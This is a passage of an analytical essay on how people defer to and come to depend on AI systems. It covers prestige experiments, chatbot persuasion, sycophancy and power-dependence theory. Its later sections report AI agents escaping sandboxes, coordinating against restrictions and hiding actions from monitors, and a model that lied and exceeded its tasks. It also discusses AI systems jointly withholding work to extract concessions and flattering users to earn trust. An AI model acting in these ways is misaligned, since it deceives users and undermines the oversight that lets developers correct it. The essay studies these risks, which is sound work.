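Here P is how often others have followed the candidate, with recent occasions counting for more, and s is prestige sensitivity. An observer is twice as likely to copy a candidate with twice the weight. Prestige makes no difference when s is 0, and the weight is proportional to 1 + P when s is 1. When s is above 1, the weight grows faster than 1 + P, so a small lead in followers brings a larger lead in influence.

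All individuals in this simulation were equally skilled, so only luck could have put one ahead of the others. Yet with distance removed, the whole population followed a single individual once s reached 1.5.

To find out how sensitive real people are to prestige, Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 people online and put them in 80 groups of ten. Everyone saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and had to say which colour was more common. The split was always 42 to 38, and people got about 65 per cent of the answers right. After ten rounds alone, they played 40 rounds in which they gave an answer and then had to pick a group member to copy. A table showed how often others had copied each member, and how many of that member's most recent answers had been right. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy.

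The estimate of s was 2.76, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.61 to 2.91. Suppose that others have followed Ana three times and Ben seven times, so that 1 + P is 4 for Ana and 8 for Ben. Ben's weight is then 2^2.76, or about 6.8, times Ana's. An observer choosing only between them, with nothing else to go on, would copy Ben about 87 per cent of the time. If s were 1, the observer would copy Ben 67 per cent of the time.

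The figure of 6.8 describes the pull of prestige alone. People in the experiment also looked at accuracy, and the statistical model that Morgan and colleagues fitted to their choices handles prestige slightly differently from the formula above. On a scale from 0, where everyone has equal prestige, to 1, where one person has all of it, the groups averaged 0.47, which is very unequal but less so than in the simulation. The rules forced people to copy someone in every round, so the experiment shows whom people follow when they must follow somebody, but not how willing they are to follow anyone at all.

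Morgan and colleagues did not test any AI systems, so applying this to AI is an inference, though a somewhat plausible one. A person deciding whether to rely on a chatbot often knows that colleagues and friends already use it, and knows much less about how often it is wrong. Distance limits how far a human leader's influence can spread, but one AI system can advise millions of people on the same day. But people choose software partly for its price and convenience, and they may not see a chatbot as someone to learn from, as they would a skilled colleague. The figure of 2.76 comes from a dot-counting task with a running tally of followers on the screen, so there is little reason to expect the same number for AI.

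### Whether deference tracks competence

This feedback would be less worrying if the people who gained followers were the ones who knew most. Morgan and colleagues tested this by varying how much of its members' records each group could see. Some groups saw only each member's latest answer, while others saw the last three, five or ten.

In groups that saw one answer, people gave prestige 3.35 times as much weight as accuracy when choosing whom to copy. The ratio fell to 0.70 in groups that saw three answers and 0.40 in groups that saw ten. People relied on prestige most when they had little information about accuracy. This is reasonable, because a person's popularity may reflect good answers that other people saw and you missed.

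People relied on prestige most heavily in the groups that saw one answer, but everybody in those groups lacked the same information. Prestige there was at best weakly linked to accuracy (an estimated effect of 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.17), and several poor performers attracted many followers. The link was much stronger, at 0.41, in the groups that saw ten answers.

Morgan and colleagues also ran an evolutionary simulation in which individuals differed in ability and left more offspring if they followed able people. Prestige sensitivity evolved to about 3, close to the value in the experiment, which suggests that following popular people is usually beneficial. The simulated individuals always gave prestige more weight than accuracy, even when they had good information about accuracy, but the human participants did not. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people discount prestige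 because, in real life, factors unrelated to skill can distort it.

*Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* (Brand and Mesoudi, 2019) found one such distortion in 30 established groups of five people in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands and chess clubs. The members answered 40 general-knowledge questions, such as whether a camel weighs 48 or 480 kilograms, first alone and then together, and then rated one another on prestige and dominance. Prestige had no clear relation to how well a person had scored alone (−0.09, with an 89 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.01). People whom the others had named beforehand as influential, such as a captain or an administrator, received higher ratings for both prestige and dominance.

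However, the groups were good at spotting knowledge when they needed it. Each group voted for one member to answer a bonus round for it, and the best-scoring group won £500. Members tended to vote for the people with the highest individual scores, although they had never seen those scores, and prestige ratings did not predict the vote. They had apparently learned who knew most from ten minutes of answering questions together. Their judgement was still biased, since women were less likely to win the vote although they had scored as well as men.

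Brand and Mesoudi suggest that prestige may be specific to an activity, so that a chess club's best player gets no extra deference on art history. If deference to AI works like this, people who trust a system with code would not automatically trust it on marriage or politics. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, offer weak evidence that it does. They gave 55 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults most often (35 per cent), followed by AI (28 per cent). They mostly chose AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted people less chose AI more often, so some of the trust in AI may reflect disappointment with people.

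Together, the studies of human groups suggest that people defer to competent members when they can see the competence for themselves. How well people can see an AI's competence depends on the task. A programmer can run the AI's code to see whether it works, but a tenant who asks about a clause in a lease may not discover a mistake for years, if ever.

### How often people follow wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people, that tested how people respond to bad advice from a chatbot. Participants took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a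 chatbot as often as they liked (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Those with the chatbot didn't know the researchers had programmed it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

In one of three experiments, 359 people solved puzzles and could consult a chatbot. On the puzzles where they chose to consult it, they followed it 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Across all three experiments, people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, according to Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

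Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy to about 31 per cent, and having the chatbot made them more confident even when it misled them. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people who enjoy thinking hard, or who are good at unfamiliar problems, rejected more of the wrong answers. Time limits and incentives changed overall performance, but Shaw and Nave found that faulty advice lowered accuracy under all these conditions.

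Someone who can't check an adviser's answers will follow good and bad ones alike, and if the adviser is usually right, that may be the best policy available. Following a wrong answer therefore isn't necessarily careless. The difference between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones is more informative than the rate for wrong answers alone, because it shows how well people can tell good advice from bad.

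*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides another measure of that difference. The AI was right on 75 per cent of trials, and the researchers varied how much detail and explanation came with its advice.

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, 359 people | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, basic interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
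| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The tasks are too different to compare the rates closely, but in each case people followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. Richer explanations led them to accept more of whatever the AI recommended but did not detectably improve their ability to catch its mistakes.

The same experiment also gives some support to deference. Across all conditions, people rejected correct advice on 20.8 per cent of trials and incorrect advice on 9.7 per cent, so their decision to follow or overrule the AI was right on 63.9 per cent of trials. Always following it would have been right on 75 per cent. These participants were not good enough at spotting errors to gain from overruling an adviser that was usually right.

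The same habit is harmful when the adviser is bad. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong and people were free to say that they didn't know. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and felt more confident, but their answers were correct about a third as often. They also gave fewer correct answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more often, but much of the effect remained.

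None of these results shows where the trust came from. The participants may have had good experiences with other chatbots, known that many people use them, or wanted to finish quickly. The experiments are strong evidence that people can defer to an AI system well beyond what it deserves, but weaker evidence that competence caused the deference, since none of them first let people watch an AI perform well over time and then tested how far they would defer to it.

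### Persuasion without accuracy

In those experiments, people mostly asked for an answer and accepted it. An AI can also change the minds of people who initially disagree with it. Someone who is persuaded has considered some reasons, unlike someone who simply defers, but persuasion is close to deference when the listener can't check those reasons.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information.

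The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The AI's lead over them narrowed to 4.1 points.

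The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one.

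Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how strongly they felt that the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim adds a little persuasion, whether a longer list is more likely to include one that appeals to a particular listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under any of these explanations, an AI could gain influence by making many claims without being more accurate than its rivals.

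In the fourth experiment, the effect also extended to donations. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

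When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation with an AI therefore has little lasting effect on opinions. Redhead and colleagues similarly found that students' prestige faded quickly unless something renewed it. An assistant that a person consults every day has many chances to renew its influence, though the persuasion experiments did not test repeated conversations. Their participants had also agreed to chat with a stranger for pay, and people who would refuse might respond differently.

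### When users hand over decisions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. An AI model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger model rated the rest on several scales with four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's.

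One scale measured how far users treated Claude as an authority. In a mild case, a user might call it the expert on some subject, and in a moderate case, a user might regularly place its judgement above their own. In severe cases, users submitted to it completely, sometimes calling it "Master". Two other scales covered users who relied on Claude for moral judgements or personal decisions. Anthropic gives approximate rates for all three.

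| What users did | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Left moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Left personal decisions or actions to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Explicit submission to an AI is therefore rare. Users left personal decisions to Claude, to a moderate or severe degree, in about 1 conversation in 110, more than twenty times as often as they treated it as an authority to the same degree. Most of these users asked what they should do, or for a message to send to a partner, without describing Claude as wise or powerful, and they often used the answer unchanged.

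Most users who treated Claude as an authority cast it as an expert, mentor or adviser, the roles closest to prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense. Others treated it as an owner, a god or a parent, which has less to do with skill. The classifier also mistakenly counted some users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

These rates probably miss much of the deference. The filter removed most technical conversations, so a programmer who accepts pages of code without reading them would not appear. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether someone came back every morning for instructions. Even at a rate of 1 in 3,900, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases of users treating it as an authority every day.

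Sharma and colleagues are concerned about conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to moral judgements that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. All three kinds became more common as users treated Claude more as an authority. The researchers do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors, and whether people's deference to an AI is legitimate is a separate question.

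To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms more favorably than average. The comparison includes no separate figure for treating Claude as an authority. It also can't show that users liked the risky parts, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. It does at least suggest that these users did not find the risky conversations off-putting.

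### How flattery earns trust without competence

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophancy. Typically, a user asked whether it was crazy to suspect something, such as that colleagues were spying on them. Claude emphatically endorsed the suspicion, and the user came back with a larger version of it. Claude introduced falsehoods of its own much less often.

One reason people trust advisers who agree with them may be that, when they can't check an answer, they judge it by whether it matches what they already think. For example, a user might answer 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and an honest expert 90 per cent, with each making mistakes independently of the other. They would both be right 54 per cent of the time and both be wrong 4 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 58 per cent of questions. If the user treats agreement as a sign of accuracy,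 the expert seems to be right only 58 per cent of the time. A flatterer who always agrees seems to be right every time, although it is right only as often as the user, 60 per cent of the time.

The flatterer loses this advantage once the user learns the true answers and can see that the expert was right 90 per cent of the time and the flatterer only 60. Sycophancy should therefore earn the most trust on questions where the truth comes out late or not at all, such as what an ex-partner meant. Morgan and colleagues found that people relied on popularity under the same conditions.

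Users' ratings of Claude fit this explanation. Approval was below average when a user had apparently acted on Claude's words and come to regret it, but above average when a user had apparently adopted a false belief. The users with regrets had learned from events that the advice was bad, while most of those with a false belief gave no sign of having discovered the mistake. This evidence is only suggestive, because other differences between the two groups could also explain the ratings.

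Signals other than agreement can also mislead people about an adviser's ability. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that an AI can display confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it has shown any competence. A fluent explanation can also make people more willing to accept a recommendation without revealing its actual basis. This may partly explain why richer explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* increased compliance without improving people's judgement.

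Training could make all this worse. Developers often train a chatbot with the help of a preference model, a second system that predicts which of several replies people would like best. If people like flattery, the chatbot may learn to flatter. Sharma and colleagues tested for this effect with 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out replies that would weaken a user's own judgement. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model to select among them, which changed the share of harmful replies little. Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so a model trained only on users' approval might give a worse result. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but adds that reducing it further would not be enough, because many users ask the AI to decide for them.

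Users may give a conversation a thumbs up without coming back. In the riskiest subjects, such as relationships, Sharma and colleagues found that rates of potential harm tended to be higher in months when the subject made up a larger share of conversations. This could be because users returned to an AI that flattered them, or because more vulnerable people had started to use Claude. A more direct test would assign people at random to a flattering or a candid version of the same assistant, and record which group used it more over the following months.

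If flattery does earn trust in this way, an AI with an instrumental motive for influence would keep people's trust more safely by being accurate where they can check its work, as with code. In private matters that nobody can check, it could gain much the same trust by agreeing with them.

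## How deference turns into dependence

A woman who follows an AI's advice every day can still ignore it when she dislikes a recommendation. As long as she loses little by ignoring it, the AI has influence over her but hardly any power. People follow weather forecasts for years without the forecasters gaining any say in how they vote. But once she can no longer manage without the help, whoever supplies it can ask for something in exchange for continuing.

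### Power as another's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on this observation. He thought it a mistake to call people powerful in general, since someone may dominate one neighbour and take orders from another. Power belongs to a relation between two parties, and he wrote it as

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A supplies. It falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere, allowing for what B would lose by switching. Emerson did not say exactly how these two factors combine, because he believed that experiments should settle the question.

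One of Emerson's examples concerns two children who are each other's only playmate. They take turns because they need each other equally. Then a third child moves in nearby and gets to know only one of them. Emerson predicted that the child with two playmates would slowly come to dominate her old friend, who would agree to her proposals more and more often. This could happen without the dominant child planning it or understanding why.

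Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. A can have this power without using it, and it becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. If an AI's users depend on it heavily, nobody will see the power this gives it as long as it never asks for anything they object to.

Dependence is also mutual. An AI system needs electricity, chips and people to maintain them, and its developer needs paying customers. For Emerson, A has an advantage over B only to the extent that B depends on A more than A depends on B. Who can withhold the help also matters. If a firm relies on an AI service, the company that sells the service can raise the price or cut the firm off. The AI itself gains this kind of power only if it can refuse to work, or if people put up with its behaviour because they need it too much to give it up.

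People can depend on an AI without deferring to it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a study led by Google researchers. One of them, an American medical student, asked for investment advice and discovered only after a long exchange that the chatbot had invented a key figure. He kept using it, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." A business owner's chatbot promised her a presentation for investors, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She also kept using it, because she felt it had helped her with much larger things, including leaving a religious cult.

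These users put up with errors because they felt the AI let them do more with their lives. Someone like the medical student might check every answer and still find it hard to stop using the AI. Dependence therefore does not require the readiness to follow wrong answers that Shaw and Nave measured, although people who accept answers without checking them probably get less practice at working without the AI.

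### One system or all of them

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with its favourite AI system, 90 with the best rival and 40 with no AI. If it loses its favourite, it switches to the rival and earns 10 less. If it loses every AI system, it earns 60 less. Any single system therefore has little leverage over the firm, but AI systems as a class have a lot.

The AI systems could demand more together than the favourite could alone. If only the favourite refused to work without a concession, the firm would do better to agree if the concession cost it 8, but would switch to the rival if it cost 15. If every AI system refused to work without the same concession, the firm would do better to agree as long as the concession cost it less than 60.

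Most real cases would fall between these extremes, because the firm could not be sure what the rival would do. Let r be the chance that the rival withdraws too, given that the favourite has. The firm's expected loss from refusing a demand is then

10(1 − r) + 60r = 10 + 50r

At r = 0.2 the expected loss is 20, twice what it would be if the rival were certain to step in. The firm would give in to a demand that cost it 15 once r rose above 0.1. Even a fairly small chance that AI systems would act alike can therefore give each one much more power than the competition between them suggests.

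Shared training is one reason AI systems from different companies might act alike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a habit can pass between them. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other developers, such as Llama 3.1 405B, now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but if two systems had picked up a more serious fault this way, a customer who switched from one to the other would encounter the same fault, even though the systems had never communicated.

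Shared goals alone would have a weaker effect. Two systems that wanted more computing power might benefit if both held out for it, but either could do better by continuing to work and taking the other's customers. Human strikes have the same problem when some workers are willing to cross the picket line.

Coordination would remove that difficulty. Emerson distinguished between having several possible partners and facing a coalition. When the neglected child in his example makes friends with the newcomer, all three children have alternatives and nobody dominates. If two of them instead agree to deal with the third as a unit, the third faces a single, stronger party. Rival AI systems normally give customers a choice, which limits the power of each system. If the systems coordinated, customers would lose that choice even though the number of suppliers stayed the same. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue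 AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) mentions disclosures that AI agents had coordinated to break out of their isolated test environments. Agents can evidently cooperate against human restrictions, but cooperation between competing companies' systems against their customers would be a further step.

The larger figure can also matter when no AI does anything. If a government wanted to halt all advanced AI after a serious accident, the firm would stand to lose 60 and would have a strong reason to lobby against the halt.

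### How the alternatives get worse

Dependence can grow even if the AI doesn't improve, because the alternative to using it can get worse. Suppose the firm earned 70 before it adopted AI. If it stopped using AI in the first month, it would return to 70. But its competitors also adopt AI and cut their prices, so the firm could now earn only 55 without it. The firm then lets its most experienced staff go and stops maintaining its old procedures, after which it could earn only 40 without AI. For simplicity, the table keeps its earnings with AI at 100 throughout.

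| Stage | Earns with AI | Would earn without AI | Dependence on AI as a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after adoption | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| After competitors adopt AI | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| After skills and procedures go | 100 | 40 | 60 |

AI has made this firm 30 better off than it was at the start, but losing AI would now leave it 60 worse off. A firm can therefore be right to adopt and keep AI and still end up more dependent on AI than it would have chosen.

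The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI before the centres introduced it with those they carried out without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. This comparison is well suited to measuring dependence because it shows how people perform once the help is gone. But the study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall, and only 19 doctors took part.

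Relying on AI may also keep people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those given the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study, but the experiment covered only one short session, and the programmers might have caught up later.

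Kulveit and colleagues expect this to begin even before AI can do the work. If a student believes that software will soon translate contracts as well as a lawyer can, she has less reason to spend years learning to do it. Firms that share her belief have less reason to train her. The supply of skilled people then falls, which gives firms another reason to automate. Some people Beacock and colleagues interviewed worried about losing their own skills. A man who used AI for data analysis caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum, and told himself that he was "getting dumb". These accounts show that users are aware of the risk, but they don't show how much ability users have lost.

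**Dismantled procedures.** A hospital whose nurses remember how to work on paper may still be unable to do so, because it has thrown out the forms and nobody knows who should receive them. There does not appear to be a measurement of this loss comparable to the Polish study. Organisations may also keep a human procedure but make it burdensome to use. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that an organisation's rules can give a machine's output authority. If a bank requires its loan officers to justify in writing every departure from the software's recommendation, a busy officer will seldom depart from it, whatever she thinks of the software.

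Yasseri and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023) in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely and had to give way to each other. The researchers gave some pairs automatic help with braking or steering, then kept observing them after switching it off. They found that the help had affected how drivers returned each other's concessions, which they would have missed by measuring only immediate performance. An organisation could similarly test its procedures by working without AI for a day.

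**Delegated permissions.** Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them had probably stopped approving each step and instead watched for trouble. These figures show that people grant more freedom as they gain experience, although those who liked the agent least may have stopped using it early. They do not measure how hard it would be to take that freedom back. A manager can quickly revoke an AI's access to the payroll system, but she may not dare to if nobody else knows how the payroll works.

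**Competitive pressure.** Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company which insists on close human oversight will lose ground to rivals that let AI decide. People take years to train, whereas a developer can copy an AI for the cost of the computers it runs on. The evidence that competition already forces companies to hand over decisions comes more from reports than from measurements. Siddiqui writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with his staff a voluntary pause in AI development in September 2026. He wanted rival companies to pause too, but it might be hard to get them to agree. This is evidence of pressure on a company that develops AI, but it doesn't show whether a law firm or a hospital feels the same pressure to use it.

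Dependence also varies with what other help a person has. In the study by Beacock and colleagues, people with unpredictable lives and little support used chatbots for more things, and more sensitive ones, than others did. One American woman was working several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her personal trainer, nutritionist and adviser. Emerson's theory would predict this, since people with fewer alternatives depend more on whatever help they have. The study covered only 51 people, all of whom already used AI every day, so it can't show how common such cases are.

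### How people could lose influence without a power-seeking AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no AI tried to gain any. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less obvious, that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

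Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn their living by supplying it. The customers can pay because their own work is useful to somebody. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers have had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, and a community it ruins tends to lose out to others.

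Emerson's equation implies that people have power over institutions because institutions depend on them. If AI did the work, institutions would depend on people less, and people would have less power over them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought, and an employer that could replace its workers with software would have little to fear from a strike.

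People might notice this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would succeed, because each part of society affects the others. For example, voters could pass laws to protect human jobs. But companies that profit from automation would grow richer, and could spend the money on lobbying and changing public opinion. Laws more favourable to automation would then make them richer still.

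In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable and may even get richer through investments or state benefits, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence would probably be permanent and could end in human extinction. They don't think making each AI do what its designers intend would be enough to prevent this, because an obedient AI working for a company will help that company do without staff.

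If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an AI with an instrumental motive for influence might not need threats or a plan, because it could gain influence by doing its job well and waiting. But AI systems would not necessarily gain all the influence that people lost. The owners of AI companies might gain much of it, as Kulveit and colleagues recognise.

The argument relies on a prediction about work that past experience does not support, since a century of new machinery left labour's share of American income roughly unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to others, whereas AI may come to compete with people at almost all mental work. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it does not settle how much of the economy would still need people, or for how long.

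### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves too little room for opposition, because each development in its account strengthens the next. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may or may not walk through.

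Jedlička stresses that people act on what they expect to happen. If depositors believe a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. In the same way, fear of what AI will do could set off strikes, bans and political conflict long before AI had replaced many workers. He expects sudden breaks and perhaps serious social conflict, rather than the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

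His objection makes an unopposed decline look less likely, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Emerson's theory suggests that the outcome depends heavily on timing. Emerson listed four ways the weaker party in a relationship can restore the balance. It can learn to want the other's help less, or find that help elsewhere. It can give the stronger party a greater stake in the relationship, for instance by granting it status. Or it can deny the stronger party its alternatives by forming a coalition, as workers do when they unionise.

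At least two of these become harder as dependence grows. Finding another source of help is harder once the skills have gone, and a strike works only while the employer can't replace the strikers. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early on, before people saw much harm to resist. Jedlička's point about expectations matters most here, because people who fear a future loss may act before they suffer it.

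Another objection is that people can keep their influence without doing useful work. Pensioners in most democracies receive an income and vote in large numbers, though few have jobs. This suggests that laws and customs can protect people whom the economy no longer needs. But pensioners live in states that still need working adults, and most of those adults hope to draw a pension one day. The example is therefore weaker evidence that people would keep their influence in a state that needed hardly anyone to work.

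AI might also strengthen the resistance. A system that served its users well could explain a proposed law to them, help them organise, and check what officials were doing. The companies on the other side would also have AI, so the outcome might depend on who could afford more of it.

### What happened when OpenAI withdrew its models

If people depend on an AI, taking it away should provoke resistance. This happened in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests. It said that only about 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure was low partly because free users could no longer choose it.

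Most users had lost one system and received another that was at least as useful to them, which resembles the fall from 100 to 90. Users attached to GPT-4o's particular manner had no good alternative, so they lost much more. OpenAI gave in to them because it depended on their subscriptions and goodwill. This did not require GPT-4o to have any goals. The case shows that a fairly small group of dependent users can delay the removal of an AI system by about six months, but that the developer can still remove it in the end.

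OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models the company intended to release. The pause followed an attack in July by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered.

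A second pause came in September. According to iProfesional's *OpenAI frena sus modelos de IA tras una fuga del entorno*, an agent trying to identify the author of a blog post found a flaw in its isolated environment, reached the internet and sent 19 queries to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 12 minutes, and a staff member looked at it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run. OpenAI then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. It decided not to resume that training run.

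In the same month, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that during internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company gave up a commercially valuable product.

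The interruption was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after cancelling the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes fierce competition with Anthropic for business customers, and OpenAI promoted the new model partly by comparing it with Anthropic's best.

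These events show that a leading developer can temporarily stop its most advanced research and give up a planned release, even when competition is intense. They are much weaker evidence about dependence, because OpenAI took away nothing its customers were already using. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and nobody outside the company had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra. In the earlier example's terms, customers stayed at 100 and missed a possible improvement, so nobody tested a drop to 90 or 40. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI even stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing subscribers would have enough computing power. The coordinated pause that Altman discussed would have involved more companies, but a pause in development alone would still have left customers with the systems they had.

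The pauses do offer some evidence about OpenAI's own dependence on AI. Before it resumed training, the company tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. A company in that position could still switch off a single model fairly safely, but switching off all of them would also remove its main protection against any AI that someone else had left running.

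## What AI systems do when threats and deception are available

A company that leaves its security to AI models trusts them to keep helping even when they could gain more through threats or deception. Their record of good work is weak evidence that they will, because developers train them to be helpful.

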